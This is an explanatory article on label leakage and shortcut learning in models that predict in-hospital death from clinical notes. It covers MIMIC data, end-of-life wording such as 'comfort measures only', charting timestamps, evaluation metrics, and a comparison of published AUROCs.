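# Shortcut learning and label leakage in prediction models that read clinical notes

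## Clinical notes and the models that read them

Hospital staff write much of a patient's record as free text, and for at least ten years researchers have trained models on that text to predict the outcome of a stay, most often whether the patient will die before leaving. Many of these models score well on past records, but part of the score can come from sentences that reveal the outcome, which researchers call label leakage, or from record-keeping habits that happen to correlate with it, a form of shortcut learning. In either case, the score overstates how well the model could predict outcomes that are not yet known.

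In an invented case with common details, a 78-year-old man has spent five days on a ventilator in intensive care. At 2 p.m. the doctors meet his family, who agree that he should receive comfort measures only, meaning treatment for pain and distress but nothing to prolong life. The nurse records this in the notes. At 3 p.m. a model processes the notes and puts his risk of dying in hospital at 97%. He dies at 10 p.m. In a table of results, this counts as an excellent prediction made seven hours ahead, but at 2 p.m. everyone at the bedside already expected him to die.

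A do-not-resuscitate decision can come only hours before death. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,259 patients who died after admission to intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2019 and 2020. About 70% of them had a comfort-measures-only order when they died. The median time from a do-not-resuscitate decision to death ranged from roughly 8 to 11.5 hours across the racial groups in the study. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, gives a similar example, in which staff disconnect a ventilator after the family decides to withdraw care. According to the guide, strong features recorded so close to the event will "rather detect than predict the outcome".

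### MIMIC, and why one hospital matters so much

Beth Israel Deaconess is also the source of MIMIC, a family of public databases of de-identified hospital records that most research on clinical notes relies on. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012, and its notes table has 2,083,180 rows, according to MIMIC's documentation.

Few hospitals let outsiders see their clinical notes. The notes contain names, dates and places throughout, and Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, say that the cost and complexity of removing them are often the major barrier to sharing. Goodwin and Demner-Fushman (2022), in *Clinical Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE)*, considered three well-known collections of notes for a benchmark. The University of Pittsburgh no longer offered its collection freely, and the n2c2 challenge sets were small and specialised, which left MIMIC-III. To access MIMIC-III,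 researchers must complete a training course and sign a data use agreement.

Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, counted more than 1,500 citations of the article describing MIMIC-IV by May 2025 and warned of "single-source bias", meaning that findings may hold only for one Boston teaching hospital, its patients and its software. MIMIC-IV's note module also contains only discharge summaries and radiology reports, so researchers who need the notes that nurses and doctors wrote during a stay have to use the older MIMIC-III, whose patients date from 2012 or earlier.

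### Who writes what, and when

A doctor writes the admission note when the patient arrives, recording the complaint, the history, the examination and the first plan. Progress notes follow, usually daily, with what has changed and what the team intends to do. Nurses typically summarise the events of their shift, according to PhysioNet's *Notes* (2011), a guide to the older MIMIC-II. Radiologists report on each scan. When the stay ends, the responsible physician dictates a discharge summary covering all of it, usually including the death if the patient died.

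Nurses write most of the text produced during the stay itself. *ISeeU2* (Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2020) assembled 226,082 MIMIC-III notes, of which 56% were in the two nursing categories, 27% were radiology notes and 12% were physicians' notes. The discharge summary, the note that most often contains the outcome, is available for almost every admission. *FineEHR* (2023) lists one for 97.57% of MIMIC-III admissions, but a physician's note for only 19.16%.

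Placing a note in time is hard because an event, the writing about it and the storage of that writing can happen at three different times. According to MIMIC's guide to its time columns, part of the difficulty comes from paper charts, on which nurses entered observations in hourly blocks. A measurement taken at 04:23 may still have a chart time of 04:00, and if the nurse validates it at 04:40, that becomes the storage time. For discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, the chart time is described in the documentation as "not necessarily when the note was fully written"; the storage time is usually when the note was completed and signed.

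A note can describe events that happened after its chart time. Suppose a doctor opens a note at nine, the patient's heart stops at eleven, and the doctor adds a line about the arrest before finishing the note at one. If the note keeps its nine o'clock chart time, a researcher who selects notes charted before ten will include the arrest. Selecting by storage time would avoid this, but MIMIC-III has no storage time for discharge summaries or radiology reports, and its discharge summaries have only a date. Barlas observes that clinicians know and allow for their colleagues' charting habits, but there is no such allowance when a model is trained on exact timestamps.

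### The vocabulary of dying in hospital

Code status is a standing order about what staff should do if a patient's heart or breathing stops. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* sets out the options at Stanford's hospital. "Full code", the default, places no limit on resuscitation. "Partial code" rules out particular measures, such as a breathing tube or chest compressions. "Do not resuscitate" (DNR) means that staff allow a natural death if the heart stops; it does not by itself end other treatment. "Comfort care" restricts treatment to symptoms, and many American hospitals call it "comfort measures only" (CMO). *The meaning of comfort measures only order sets* (Dickerson, Khalsa and colleagues, 2021) describes that label as common but unclear and inconsistent in meaning. Withdrawal of life support means stopping a ventilator, blood-pressure drugs or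 dialysis that keeps someone alive, and it often accompanies a move to comfort care.

Some of these terms reveal much more than others. In *Natural language word embeddings as a glimpse into healthcare language*, Lau, Kraljevic and colleagues (2021) searched a year of inpatient documents at King's College Hospital in London. For each phrase, they counted the patients who died within seven days of a document containing it.

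| Wording in the notes (with close variants) | Inpatients | Died within 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| "Treatment Escalation Plan" | 3,181 | 1.7% |
| "Ceiling of care", "ceiling of treatment" | 1,254 | 16.2% |
| "Not for intubation" | 184 | 27.7% |
| "Palliation", "palliative treatments only" | 1,165 | 33.5% |
| "Withdrawal of care", "withdrawal of treatment" | 67 | 56.7% |
| "End of life care", "terminal care" | 2,138 | 57.5% |
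| None of the phrases searched | 424,905 | 0.8% |

The figure for "Treatment Escalation Plan" is so low because staff used the phrase as a heading regardless of what they wrote under it. At the other end, "end of life care" is associated with a death rate about 70 times that of the control group, though more than two in five patients were still alive a week later.

Coded data from the United States show the same gradient. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* (Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 136,236 admissions. Of patients with a comfort-measures entry in the first 24 hours, 74.1% died in hospital, compared with 26.1% of those with only a limit on resuscitation and 6.5% of those under full therapy. Many such decisions come well after the first day. In *Code status orders in patients admitted to the intensive care unit*, a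 study of COVID-19, 92 of the 147 patients who died in hospital had a change of code status on the day they died.

### From word counts to large language models

To train a model, researchers pair the notes from past hospital stays with each patient's known outcome, called the label. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to match its outputs to the labels as closely as it can. This procedure does not distinguish words that describe the illness from words that describe decisions about it.

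The mechanism is easy to see in models that use word counts. In *What's in a Note?*, Boag, Doss and colleagues kept the 20 most distinctive words of each MIMIC-III note, those frequent in that note but rare across patients. They then represented each patient as a row of zeros and ones, one for each of the 17,025 words in the resulting vocabulary. A linear classifier trained to recognise male patients gave every word a weight, including 1.40 for "man", 1.06 for "he" and 1.00 for "wife". A classifier for death weights words in the same way, so if "CMO" (comfort measures only) appears mostly in the records of people who died, it will receive a large weight.

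Boag and colleagues also tried word embeddings and an LSTM. Their embeddings represent each word as 300 numbers, which are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. An LSTM is a neural network that processes the notes in order. The plain word method was best at predicting death in hospital, with an AUROC (a ranking score, defined below) of 0.821, compared with 0.814 for embeddings and 0.777 for the LSTM. They remark that the plain word method tends to do well when a few words are strongly associated with the answer.

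BERT-type encoders came next. Their developers first train them on large amounts of unlabelled text, typically by hiding words and training the network to predict them, and then fine-tune them on labelled notes. The representation of a word now depends on its sentence, so the model can distinguish "family declined comfort care" from "family chose comfort care". Large language models can make predictions without fine-tuning on labelled notes. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of clinical text tasks, gives the model an admission note and instructs it to answer "Yes" or "No", without explanation, to whether the patient will die during the current admission. This answer contains no probability, so anyone who wants to rank patients by risk has to obtain one some other way.

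More sophisticated models can still rely on words associated with end-of-life care. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Mortality Prediction* describes a neural network for patients with dementia. The top-ranked topic it used to predict death within two years included the words "hospice", "comfort", "DNR", "morphine" and "CMO".

### How researchers score a model

A prediction task needs a specified prediction time as well as a label. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) is a typical example. Its model receives notes and vital signs from the first 48 hours in intensive care and predicts, at hour 48, whether the patient will die in hospital. About 11% of the test patients died in hospital. The table takes its first three examples from this design and the next three from Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez,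 whose network used nursing notes from the first 48 hours.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The outcome the model learns to predict | Death in hospital |
| Prediction time | The moment at which the model must answer | Hour 48 in intensive care |
| Observation window | The period from which the input notes come | Hours 0 to 48 |
| AUROC | The chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | 0.863: the right order in about 86 of 100 such pairs |
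| Recall (sensitivity) | The share of deaths that the model flags | 70 of 98 deaths, or 72% |
| Precision | The share of flagged patients who die | 70 of 223 flagged, or 31% |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 die |
| Brier score | The mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome; lower is better | A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the patient dies, 0.81 if the patient lives |

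The network flagged 72% of the patients who died and correctly left 83% of survivors unflagged, and 9.78% of the patients died. Out of 1,000 patients, 98 die and the network flags 70 of them. It also flags 17% of the 902 survivors, which makes 153 false alarms. More than two in three flags are wrong, so the model's precision is below one third even though its AUROC is respectable.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration without changing its AUROC. Nyambod and colleagues found poor calibration in APACHE IVa, a standard severity score that uses first-day physiology, age, other illnesses and diagnosis but not code status. It predicted an average mortality of 39.6% for the comfort-measures group, but 74.1% died.

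For $N$ patients with predicted probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ (1 for death, 0 for survival), the Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

How good a Brier score is depends on how common death is. Assigning every patient the average risk of death scores 0.081 when 8.9% of patients die, as in the data of Nyambod and colleagues, and 0.25 when 50% die. Adding treatment limits to APACHE IVa lowered the Brier score from 0.062 to 0.058 and raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.876.

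Those gains are small for such a strong predictor, and the short observation window explains much of the reason. Only 651 of the 12,061 patients who died, about 5%, had a comfort-measures entry within the first 24 hours. In the Boston study, about 70% of those who died had such an order by the time of death. The comparison is rough because the hospitals and years differ, but the phrase will appear far more often in a model's input if that input covers the whole stay rather than only the first day. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which studies clinical event sequences, reports results for 24 hours, 48 hours and the full stay.

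### What a held-out test cannot expose

Before training, researchers set some patients aside. *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction* (Grnarova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned 80% of its 31,244 MIMIC-III patients to training, 10% to validation (for choosing between versions of the model) and 10% to the final test. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling* (2025) keeps all of a patient's visits on the same side of the split, so that training on some of a patient's visits cannot inflate the results on others.

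Randomly assigning each patient to either the training or the test set guards against memorised patients. It doesn't guard against cues that come from a hospital's writing habits, because random assignment spreads them about equally across both sets. If "CMO" (comfort measures only) precedes most deaths among the training patients, it also precedes most deaths among the test patients, so relying on the abbreviation raises the model's test score.

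A cue can do this even if few notes contain it. *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction* reports that only 0.85% of its notes mention hospice, and concludes that explicit signs of dying are rare. But each patient has many notes. The cohort of Grnarova and colleagues had 812,158 notes, about 26 per patient, and 13.82% of the patients died in hospital. If 70% of those who died had just one note with an explicit sign of dying, those notes would make up less than 0.4% of the total.

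Models can also learn documentation habits, and splitting the data into training and test sets won't expose this if both sets share the same habits. In the data of Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, nursing notes averaged 1,431 words for patients who died and 1,233 for survivors. Their network required inputs of equal length, so they filled short ones with blank padding. When they computed how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction, most of the padding counted as evidence for survival, which showed that the network had picked up on length. Sicker patients may well generate more text, so length could be a real sign of risk, but its relationship to risk would shift with any change in how nurses chart. They had tested the network by cross-validation, with five portions of the data taking turns as the test set, and took the consistent results as evidence of good generalisation.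 But all five portions came from the same hospital, so the results would have been about as consistent if the network had learned only length.

Testing a model at a second hospital can catch some shortcuts, because local habits differ. It would probably not catch reliance on a phrase like "comfort measures only". Staff in London and Boston may use different words for end-of-life care, but in both cities those words go with a much higher death rate than usual, so a model that had learned both vocabularies could score well in both places. Judging whether such a score is meaningful requires comparing when the phrase entered the record with when the prediction was needed.

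## When outcome information in a note counts as leakage

A note written after a patient has died cannot help anyone predict the death, and every definition of leakage covers it. Sentences written before the death are harder to classify. In the case of the 78-year-old man, a model on the ward could use the nurse's record of the family's decision in time to make a prediction, even though the staff already knew about the decision.

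### Leakage and shortcut learning

Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, in *Leakage in data mining*, define leakage as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". Researchers who work with hospital data disagree about what makes information legitimate. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, define leakage by availability, so a doctor's order that is already on the screen is not leakage, though they count a model's dependence on it as a separate problem. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* distinguishes temporal leaks, where future data help to "predict" past events, from outcome leaks, where the predictors contain the outcome. A broader definition suits notes better, because a sentence can be available and still make the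 prediction pointless. Under this definition, label leakage is information about the outcome in a model's inputs that would be unavailable, or useless, at the prediction time.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Some rules fail even on the training data, and overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on held-out examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended solution still works.

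One demonstration of shortcut learning uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The trained network did well on new pictures with the same layout. It did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

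A model can learn a shortcut without any leaked information. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. The token was in the image from the start and did not show how the individual case turned out. Note length, which Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez's network had picked up on, may be a similar shortcut in text.

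Leakage can also occur without a shortcut in this sense. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, examines public datasets in which a questionnaire score determines the label and the questionnaire's items are among the inputs. A model that adds up the items recovers the label, and it would do so in any clinic that scores the questionnaire the same way. None of the inputs come from after the time of prediction, but the model has only reconstructed the rule used to assign the label.

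The phrase "comfort measures only" resembles the questionnaire more than the metal token, since its link with death holds in most hospitals. Whether it is also a shortcut depends on what the model is for. If the model is meant to warn doctors about patients whose outcome is still undecided, those patients' notes won't contain the phrase, and a rule built on it will fail for them. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Hardly anyone would disagree about the intended solution in the stars and moons example, but people do disagree about it when the notes contain a doctor's opinion.

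### Why "no time machine" is not enough

The usual safeguard against leakage is the "no time machine" rule, which excludes anything that entered the record after the prediction time. In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis and colleagues (2023) argue that avoiding leakage requires more nuance, and propose considering the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. They distinguish appropriate from inappropriate leakage, so a model is not necessarily flawed because its inputs contain outcome information.

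For models that read notes, cadence can mean how often and when the model predicts. If a model runs once, at hour 24, few of the notes it reads will contain comfort-care decisions. Another model might run every hour until the patient dies or goes home. For the 78-year-old man whose family met the doctors at 2 p.m. and who died at 10 p.m., it makes seven predictions between 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. All seven obey the rule and can be correct, but they come after the family meeting. An average over every prediction mixes them with the ones from earlier in the week, when a warning might have changed something.

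Perspective can mean whether a model is used to describe the past, classify the present or predict the future. A discharge summary is a suitable source for counting last year's deaths but not for forecasting them. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of kidney-disease models, makes a similar distinction for laboratory values. Many of the models used tests that help define the disease. According to the review, such a model can be useful for classifying patients' present state, but a high score on that task is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

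Applicability can mean which patients and decisions a prediction is useful for. An alert meant to bring a doctor to the bedside is of little use for a patient whose doctors and family have already agreed to stop life-prolonging treatment. A forecast of how many beds will be free tomorrow still applies to that patient, and "comfort measures only" is useful evidence for it. The phrase and its timestamp are the same in both cases, so a rule based on timestamps can't distinguish them.

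### How the outcome gets into the notes

Outcome information leaks most plainly through text written late, either in discharge summaries or in notes finished after their chart time. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that diagnostic codes leak in the same way, because hospitals finalise them only after discharge. The "no time machine" rule is the right remedy in these cases, if researchers can reconstruct the record as it stood at the prediction time. Yang and colleagues recommend freezing the information that was visible then, and warn that final database values are no substitute for what clinicians could see earlier.

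The rule does not address a decision recorded before it brings about the outcome. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) give the standard example in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*. A model that predicts death in hospital from all data up to the time of death could learn "if the ventilator is turned off in the preceding hour, predict death". This works because patients and families often decide to withdraw care at the terminal stage of an illness. Ghassemi and colleagues write that such a model would perform well by nearly any metric but have no clinical utility.

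The ventilator rule is accurate for two reasons. Staff turn the ventilator off because they expect the patient to die, so the event reflects their prediction. Turning it off also hastens the death, which helps make their prediction come true. A model can exploit both without learning anything about the patient's illness that the staff have missed.

A clinical note can reveal a decision well before anyone acts on it. A doctor might write in the morning that the team will remove the breathing tube once the patient's daughter arrives, and she might not arrive until evening. Similarly, "Home tomorrow if stable" reveals a planned discharge to a model that predicts discharge. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that narrative notes may reflect decisions before anyone formally carries them out, and that filtering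 by timestamp does not deal with such indirect signals. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) write that language about comfort care, family meetings and bereavement support is a consequence of a decision already taken, and that a model which detects it "has learned nothing modifiable".

Many cues reveal the outcome less directly than a ventilator order does. Ghassemi and colleagues mention models that predict a final diagnosis from records in which clinicians have already written their first hypotheses. Such a model may show only that the doctors' final diagnoses were consistent with those hypotheses. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, discuss sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Starting antibiotics for sepsis reveals that someone has recognised it. Even fever and a fast pulse can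 appear in the data when sepsis is clinically obvious but nobody has formally recorded it, and a prediction made then is less useful. Coded data have the same problem with proxies, inputs that stand in for the outcome. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for machine-learning research, cites a prominent paper on predicting high blood pressure whose results suffered from leakage through illegitimate features.

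### Windows that depend on the outcome

Leakage can also come from how researchers choose which part of each record to use, even if no sentence in it reveals the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common case in which researchers use the data from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, and the data from the whole stay for everyone else. The time since admission then helps to reveal the label. So do events typical of the last days in hospital, such as weaning from a ventilator, because they appear mainly in the records of patients without sepsis.

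Setting the prediction time by counting back from the end of the stay causes a similar problem. Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured it on 49,909 adult admissions from MIMIC-III, 5,244 of which ended in death. They used vital signs, laboratory values, drugs, fluids and demographic data, but no notes. In one version, they set the prediction time 24 hours before death or discharge and gave a linear classifier a summary of the preceding 12 hours. When both training and test data came from such windows, the AUROC was 0.963.

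Nobody on a ward could run that model as tested, because nobody knows in advance when a patient is 24 hours from discharge or death. The test is also too easy. Sherman and colleagues point out that a patient about to go home will almost certainly look healthier than one about to die, and counting back from the outcome selects those moments. They then ran a more realistic test, with predictions at regular intervals from admission onwards. A model trained on windows counted back from the outcome scored 0.831, while one trained on windows counted forward from admission scored 0.882. Counting back had therefore inflated the score in the first test and also produced a worse model.

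The effect could well be stronger with notes, because staff write about discharge plans or comfort care on the last day of a stay. Excluding notes from a fixed period before the outcome would remove some of those sentences, but the prediction time would still depend on when the outcome occurs, which nobody can foresee.

The length of an observation window can leak the outcome by itself. *A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network for predicting sepsis within the next six hours in children at Duke University's hospitals, again from coded data. The team had cut septic children's records at the moment the children met the definition of sepsis, which shortened the average record from 459.6 hours to 39.6. The other children's records averaged 77.3 hours. The network required sequences of 168 hours, so the team padded shorter records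 with zeros. A normalisation step then gave sequences with more zeros a lower mean, and the network learned to associate short records with sepsis.

The model had an AUROC of 0.936 on past data and 0.937 on a later group of patients. The team then ran it on live records for two months without showing the results to bedside staff. It raised about 30 alarms a day, where they had expected 2, and flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival, when every record is short. Retraining without the normalisation step lowered the AUROC on past data to 0.782. Record length was both the leak and the shortcut. It indicated the label in the research data, but that rule failed for patients whose stays had just begun.

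### How one phrase can raise the AUROC

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single phrase can add. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. "Comfort measures only" appears in the notes of 60 of the patients who die (a share of $s = 0.60$) and 9 of the 900 survivors ($f = 0.01$). The model is otherwise mediocre, with an AUROC of $A = 0.75$ both among patients with the phrase and among patients without it, but it ranks everyone with the phrase above everyone without it.

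Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the patient who died the higher risk score.

| Patient who died | Survivor | Number of pairs | In the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the phrase | Lacks it | 60 × 891 = 53,460 | All |
| Has the phrase | Has it | 60 × 9 = 540 | 75% |
| Lacks the phrase | Lacks it | 40 × 891 = 35,640 | 75% |
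| Lacks the phrase | Has it | 40 × 9 = 360 | None |

Dividing by 90,000 gives

$$\text{AUROC} = s(1-f) + \left[sf + (1-s)(1-f)\right]A = 0.594 + 0.402 \times 0.75 \approx 0.90 .$$

The phrase alone puts 59.4% of the pairs in the right order. Anything else the model has learned affects only the 40.2% of pairs in which both patients have the phrase or neither does.

Among the 931 patients without the phrase, 40 of whom die, the AUROC is still 0.75. A warning could matter most for these patients, and the overall AUROC of 0.90 does not measure performance on them. The phrase can even make the worse of two models score higher. By the formula, a model that can only spot the phrase ($A = 0.5$) scores about 0.80, which is higher than a model with an AUROC of 0.75 and no such phrase to rely on. Raising $A$ from 0.75 to 0.80, a real improvement, adds only 0.02 to the overall score.

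How much the phrase raises the AUROC depends mainly on $s$. If $s = 0.05$, about the share in the first-day data of Nyambod and colleagues, and the other invented numbers stay the same, the AUROC is 0.755, barely higher than without the phrase. Two studies can therefore report very different scores for equally capable models if one uses notes from the first day and the other uses notes from the whole stay.

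### The dispute over "poor prognosis"

Suppose that on the second day a doctor writes "poor prognosis", and nobody has yet limited the patient's treatment. This is an expert's opinion, recorded before the prediction time, and it does not determine the outcome. Researchers disagree about whether a model should use it.

Lasko and colleagues defend the use of such information. They observe that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and that a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. If a model can infer such things from its inputs, they see no reason it shouldn't use them to improve its performance. They also object to calling this cheating, because the algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine and uses whatever predicts the label.

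Clinicians' opinions contain predictive information. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 critically ill patients in which intensive-care physicians predicted death within six months with a C statistic (here equivalent to AUROC) of 0.76, or 0.90 when they felt confident in their predictions. Adding physicians' and nurses' predictions to a model with objective clinical variables improved it significantly. On general wards, adding signs of nurses' worry to an early-warning score raised the AUROC for deterioration from 0.86 to 0.91. Staff notice things that the coded record lacks, such as how hard a patient is working to breathe.

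But part of the physicians' accuracy may be self-fulfilling. A doctor who is sure that a patient will die is more likely to recommend withdrawing life support, and the patient then dies. Martin-Loeches and Cai raise a related worry about models that predict treatment. If documented concern triggers the intervention that serves as the outcome, the model is partly predicting the team's plan. They prefer outcomes that documentation cannot cause, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure.

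The case for using clinicians' opinions is fairly strong when adjusting death rates for severity of illness. An analyst comparing hospitals wants to know how ill the patients were, and it doesn't matter that the staff knew too. Nyambod and colleagues, for example, added treatment limits from the first day to the APACHE IVa score. Audits of quality need more care, because the opinions come from the people being audited. A hospital whose doctors habitually write gloomy notes would look better than it is. And if a surgical error on the first day leads a doctor to write "poor prognosis" on the second, adjusting for those words counts harm from the error as part of the patient's original illness. The case is therefore strongest for opinions recorded at or near admission, before the hospital's own care has had much effect.

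The objection is strongest for early warning. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, asked how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' behaviour, without direct measurements of the patient. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals, and gave the model demographic data, details available at admission and the first day's billing charges. A charge shows that staff ordered a troponin test, which helps diagnose a heart attack, but does not show the result. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published benchmark that used full records, including notes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders".

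In their example, a doctor suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that has learned from test orders still rates the patient as high risk. The words "poor prognosis" could similarly mislead a model if staff copy them from one day's note to the next after the patient has improved.

The billing data show that clinicians' behaviour is enough for a good score, but not that models with full records depend on it. The comparison is also between different populations, because the benchmark came from 216,221 patients at two hospitals. Billing data also reflect physiology, because a charge for a drug that raises blood pressure is good evidence that the patient's pressure was low. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues themselves call models of this kind valuable, as long as people remember that the models' performance depends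 on what clinicians have already done.

A more direct test is to score only the predictions made before staff responded. Yang and colleagues report such results for the sepsis model sold by Epic, a maker of hospital record software. An early version had an AUROC of 0.62 across all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Excluding predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The AUROC of an updated version fell much less, from a range of 0.82 to 0.92 in the ordinary evaluation to a range of 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures, if that order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

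Yang and colleagues caution that cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and time spans enter the test, so the drop does not measure how much of the score came from clinicians' judgement. A doctor may also have worried for an hour before ordering anything, and that worry may already have shaped the notes. Even so, the two versions show that dependence on clinicians' actions has to be measured, since it made one model useless as an early warning and barely affected the other.

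Lasko and colleagues' comparison with the radiologist is less convincing for early warning than for other uses. The radiologist adds a reading of the film to what the referring doctor suspected. A model that mainly repeats a doctor's suspicion gives that doctor no new information, and it fails for patients nobody has worried about yet. Yang and colleagues note that information may be missing precisely where resources or recognition are limited. A model could still help by passing one doctor's concern on to a colleague who has not read the note, but a search for the words "poor prognosis" would do that too.

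Martin-Loeches and Cai propose keeping the opinion and using it differently. One model would estimate the risk of deterioration over the next few hours from measurements, and another would estimate the same risk from the notes, with copied numbers removed so that it does not simply repeat the monitor. The quantity of interest is the difference

$$D = \operatorname{logit} S_{\text{phys}} - \operatorname{logit} S_{\text{narr}}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

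where $S_{\text{phys}}$ is the risk implied by the measurements and $S_{\text{narr}}$ the risk implied by the notes. If these are 50% and 10%, $D$ is about 2.2, and the measurements look much worse than the notes suggest. That could mean that the staff have missed a deterioration. It could also mean that they are busy treating it and have not yet written it down, or that a sensor is faulty. Martin-Loeches and Cai want clinicians to review such cases before anyone treats the score as evidence of a missed deterioration.

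## Published intensive-care mortality models compared by the notes they read

Published models that predict death from clinical notes have AUROCs from about 0.82 to 0.96, although nearly all the studies drew their patients from a single Boston hospital. The models differ in design and in which notes the researchers gave them, and those with the highest AUROCs used material from the whole stay.

*Unfolding Physiological State* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2014) compared three ways of timing a prediction, using data from 19,308 patients in MIMIC-II. The baseline model used only age, sex and a severity score from admission. Time-varying models used the notes from the first 12 hours, then the first 24, and so on up to 240. Retrospective models used all the notes from the stay. *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction* (Grnarova and colleagues, 2016) adopted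 the retrospective design, and *Combining LSTM and Latent Topic Modeling for Mortality Prediction* (Jo, Lee and Palaskar, 2017) adopted the time-varying one. *Sentiment in nursing notes as an indicator of out-of-hospital mortality* (Waudby-Smith, Tran and colleagues, 2018) used nursing notes from the whole stay except the last 12 hours of life.

Other researchers used notes from a short window fixed in advance. *Inclusion of Unstructured Clinical Text Improves Early Prediction of Death* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2018) used notes from the first 48 hours in hospital. *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (Marafino, Park and colleagues, 2018) used the first 24 hours in intensive care, at two Californian hospitals as well as the Boston one. *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes* (Hashir and Sawhney,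 2019) tried windows of 12, 24 and 48 hours, and *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission* (Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used only the first day. In contrast, *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* (Falcone, Forestiero and colleagues, 2026) used only discharge summaries, which are written at the end of a hospital stay.

In the table, an asterisk marks scores from models that also used coded data such as vital signs or severity scores. All the results are retrospective.

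| Study | Notes used | Left out | Outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghassemi and colleagues, 2014, baseline | None | All notes | Death in hospital | 0.771* |
| Same study, time-varying | Admission to hour 120 (best window) | Discharge summaries | Death in hospital | 0.838; 0.854* |
| Same study, retrospective | Whole stay | Discharge summaries | Death in hospital | 0.944; 0.961* |
| Grnarova and colleagues, 2016 | Whole stay | Discharge summaries | Death in hospital | 0.963 |
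| | | | Within 30 days of discharge | 0.858 |
| | | | Within a year of discharge | 0.853 |
| Jo and colleagues, 2017 | All notes so far, every 12 hours | Discharge summaries | The same three outcomes | Plotted, no figures given |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, 2018 | Nursing notes, whole stay | Last 12 hours of life | Death within 30 days of admission | 0.819* |
| Weissman and colleagues, 2018 | First 48 hours in hospital | Patients with early treatment limits | Death, or 7 or more days in intensive care | 0.89* |
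| Marafino and colleagues, 2018 | First 24 hours in intensive care | All but the 1,000 commonest terms per hospital | Death in hospital | 0.922* |
| Hashir and Sawhney, 2019 | First 12, 24 or 48 hours in intensive care | Discharge summaries; deaths in first 72 hours | Death in hospital | 0.836, 0.868, 0.889 |
| Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez, 2020 | First 48 hours in intensive care | All but nursing notes | Death in hospital | 0.863 |
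| Mahbub and colleagues, 2022 | First 24 hours after admission | Discharge summaries; deaths in first 24 hours | Death in hospital within 2 to 30 days | 0.87 falling to 0.82 |
| Falcone and colleagues, 2026 | Discharge summaries | Length of stay | Death in hospital or within 30 days of discharge | 0.940* |

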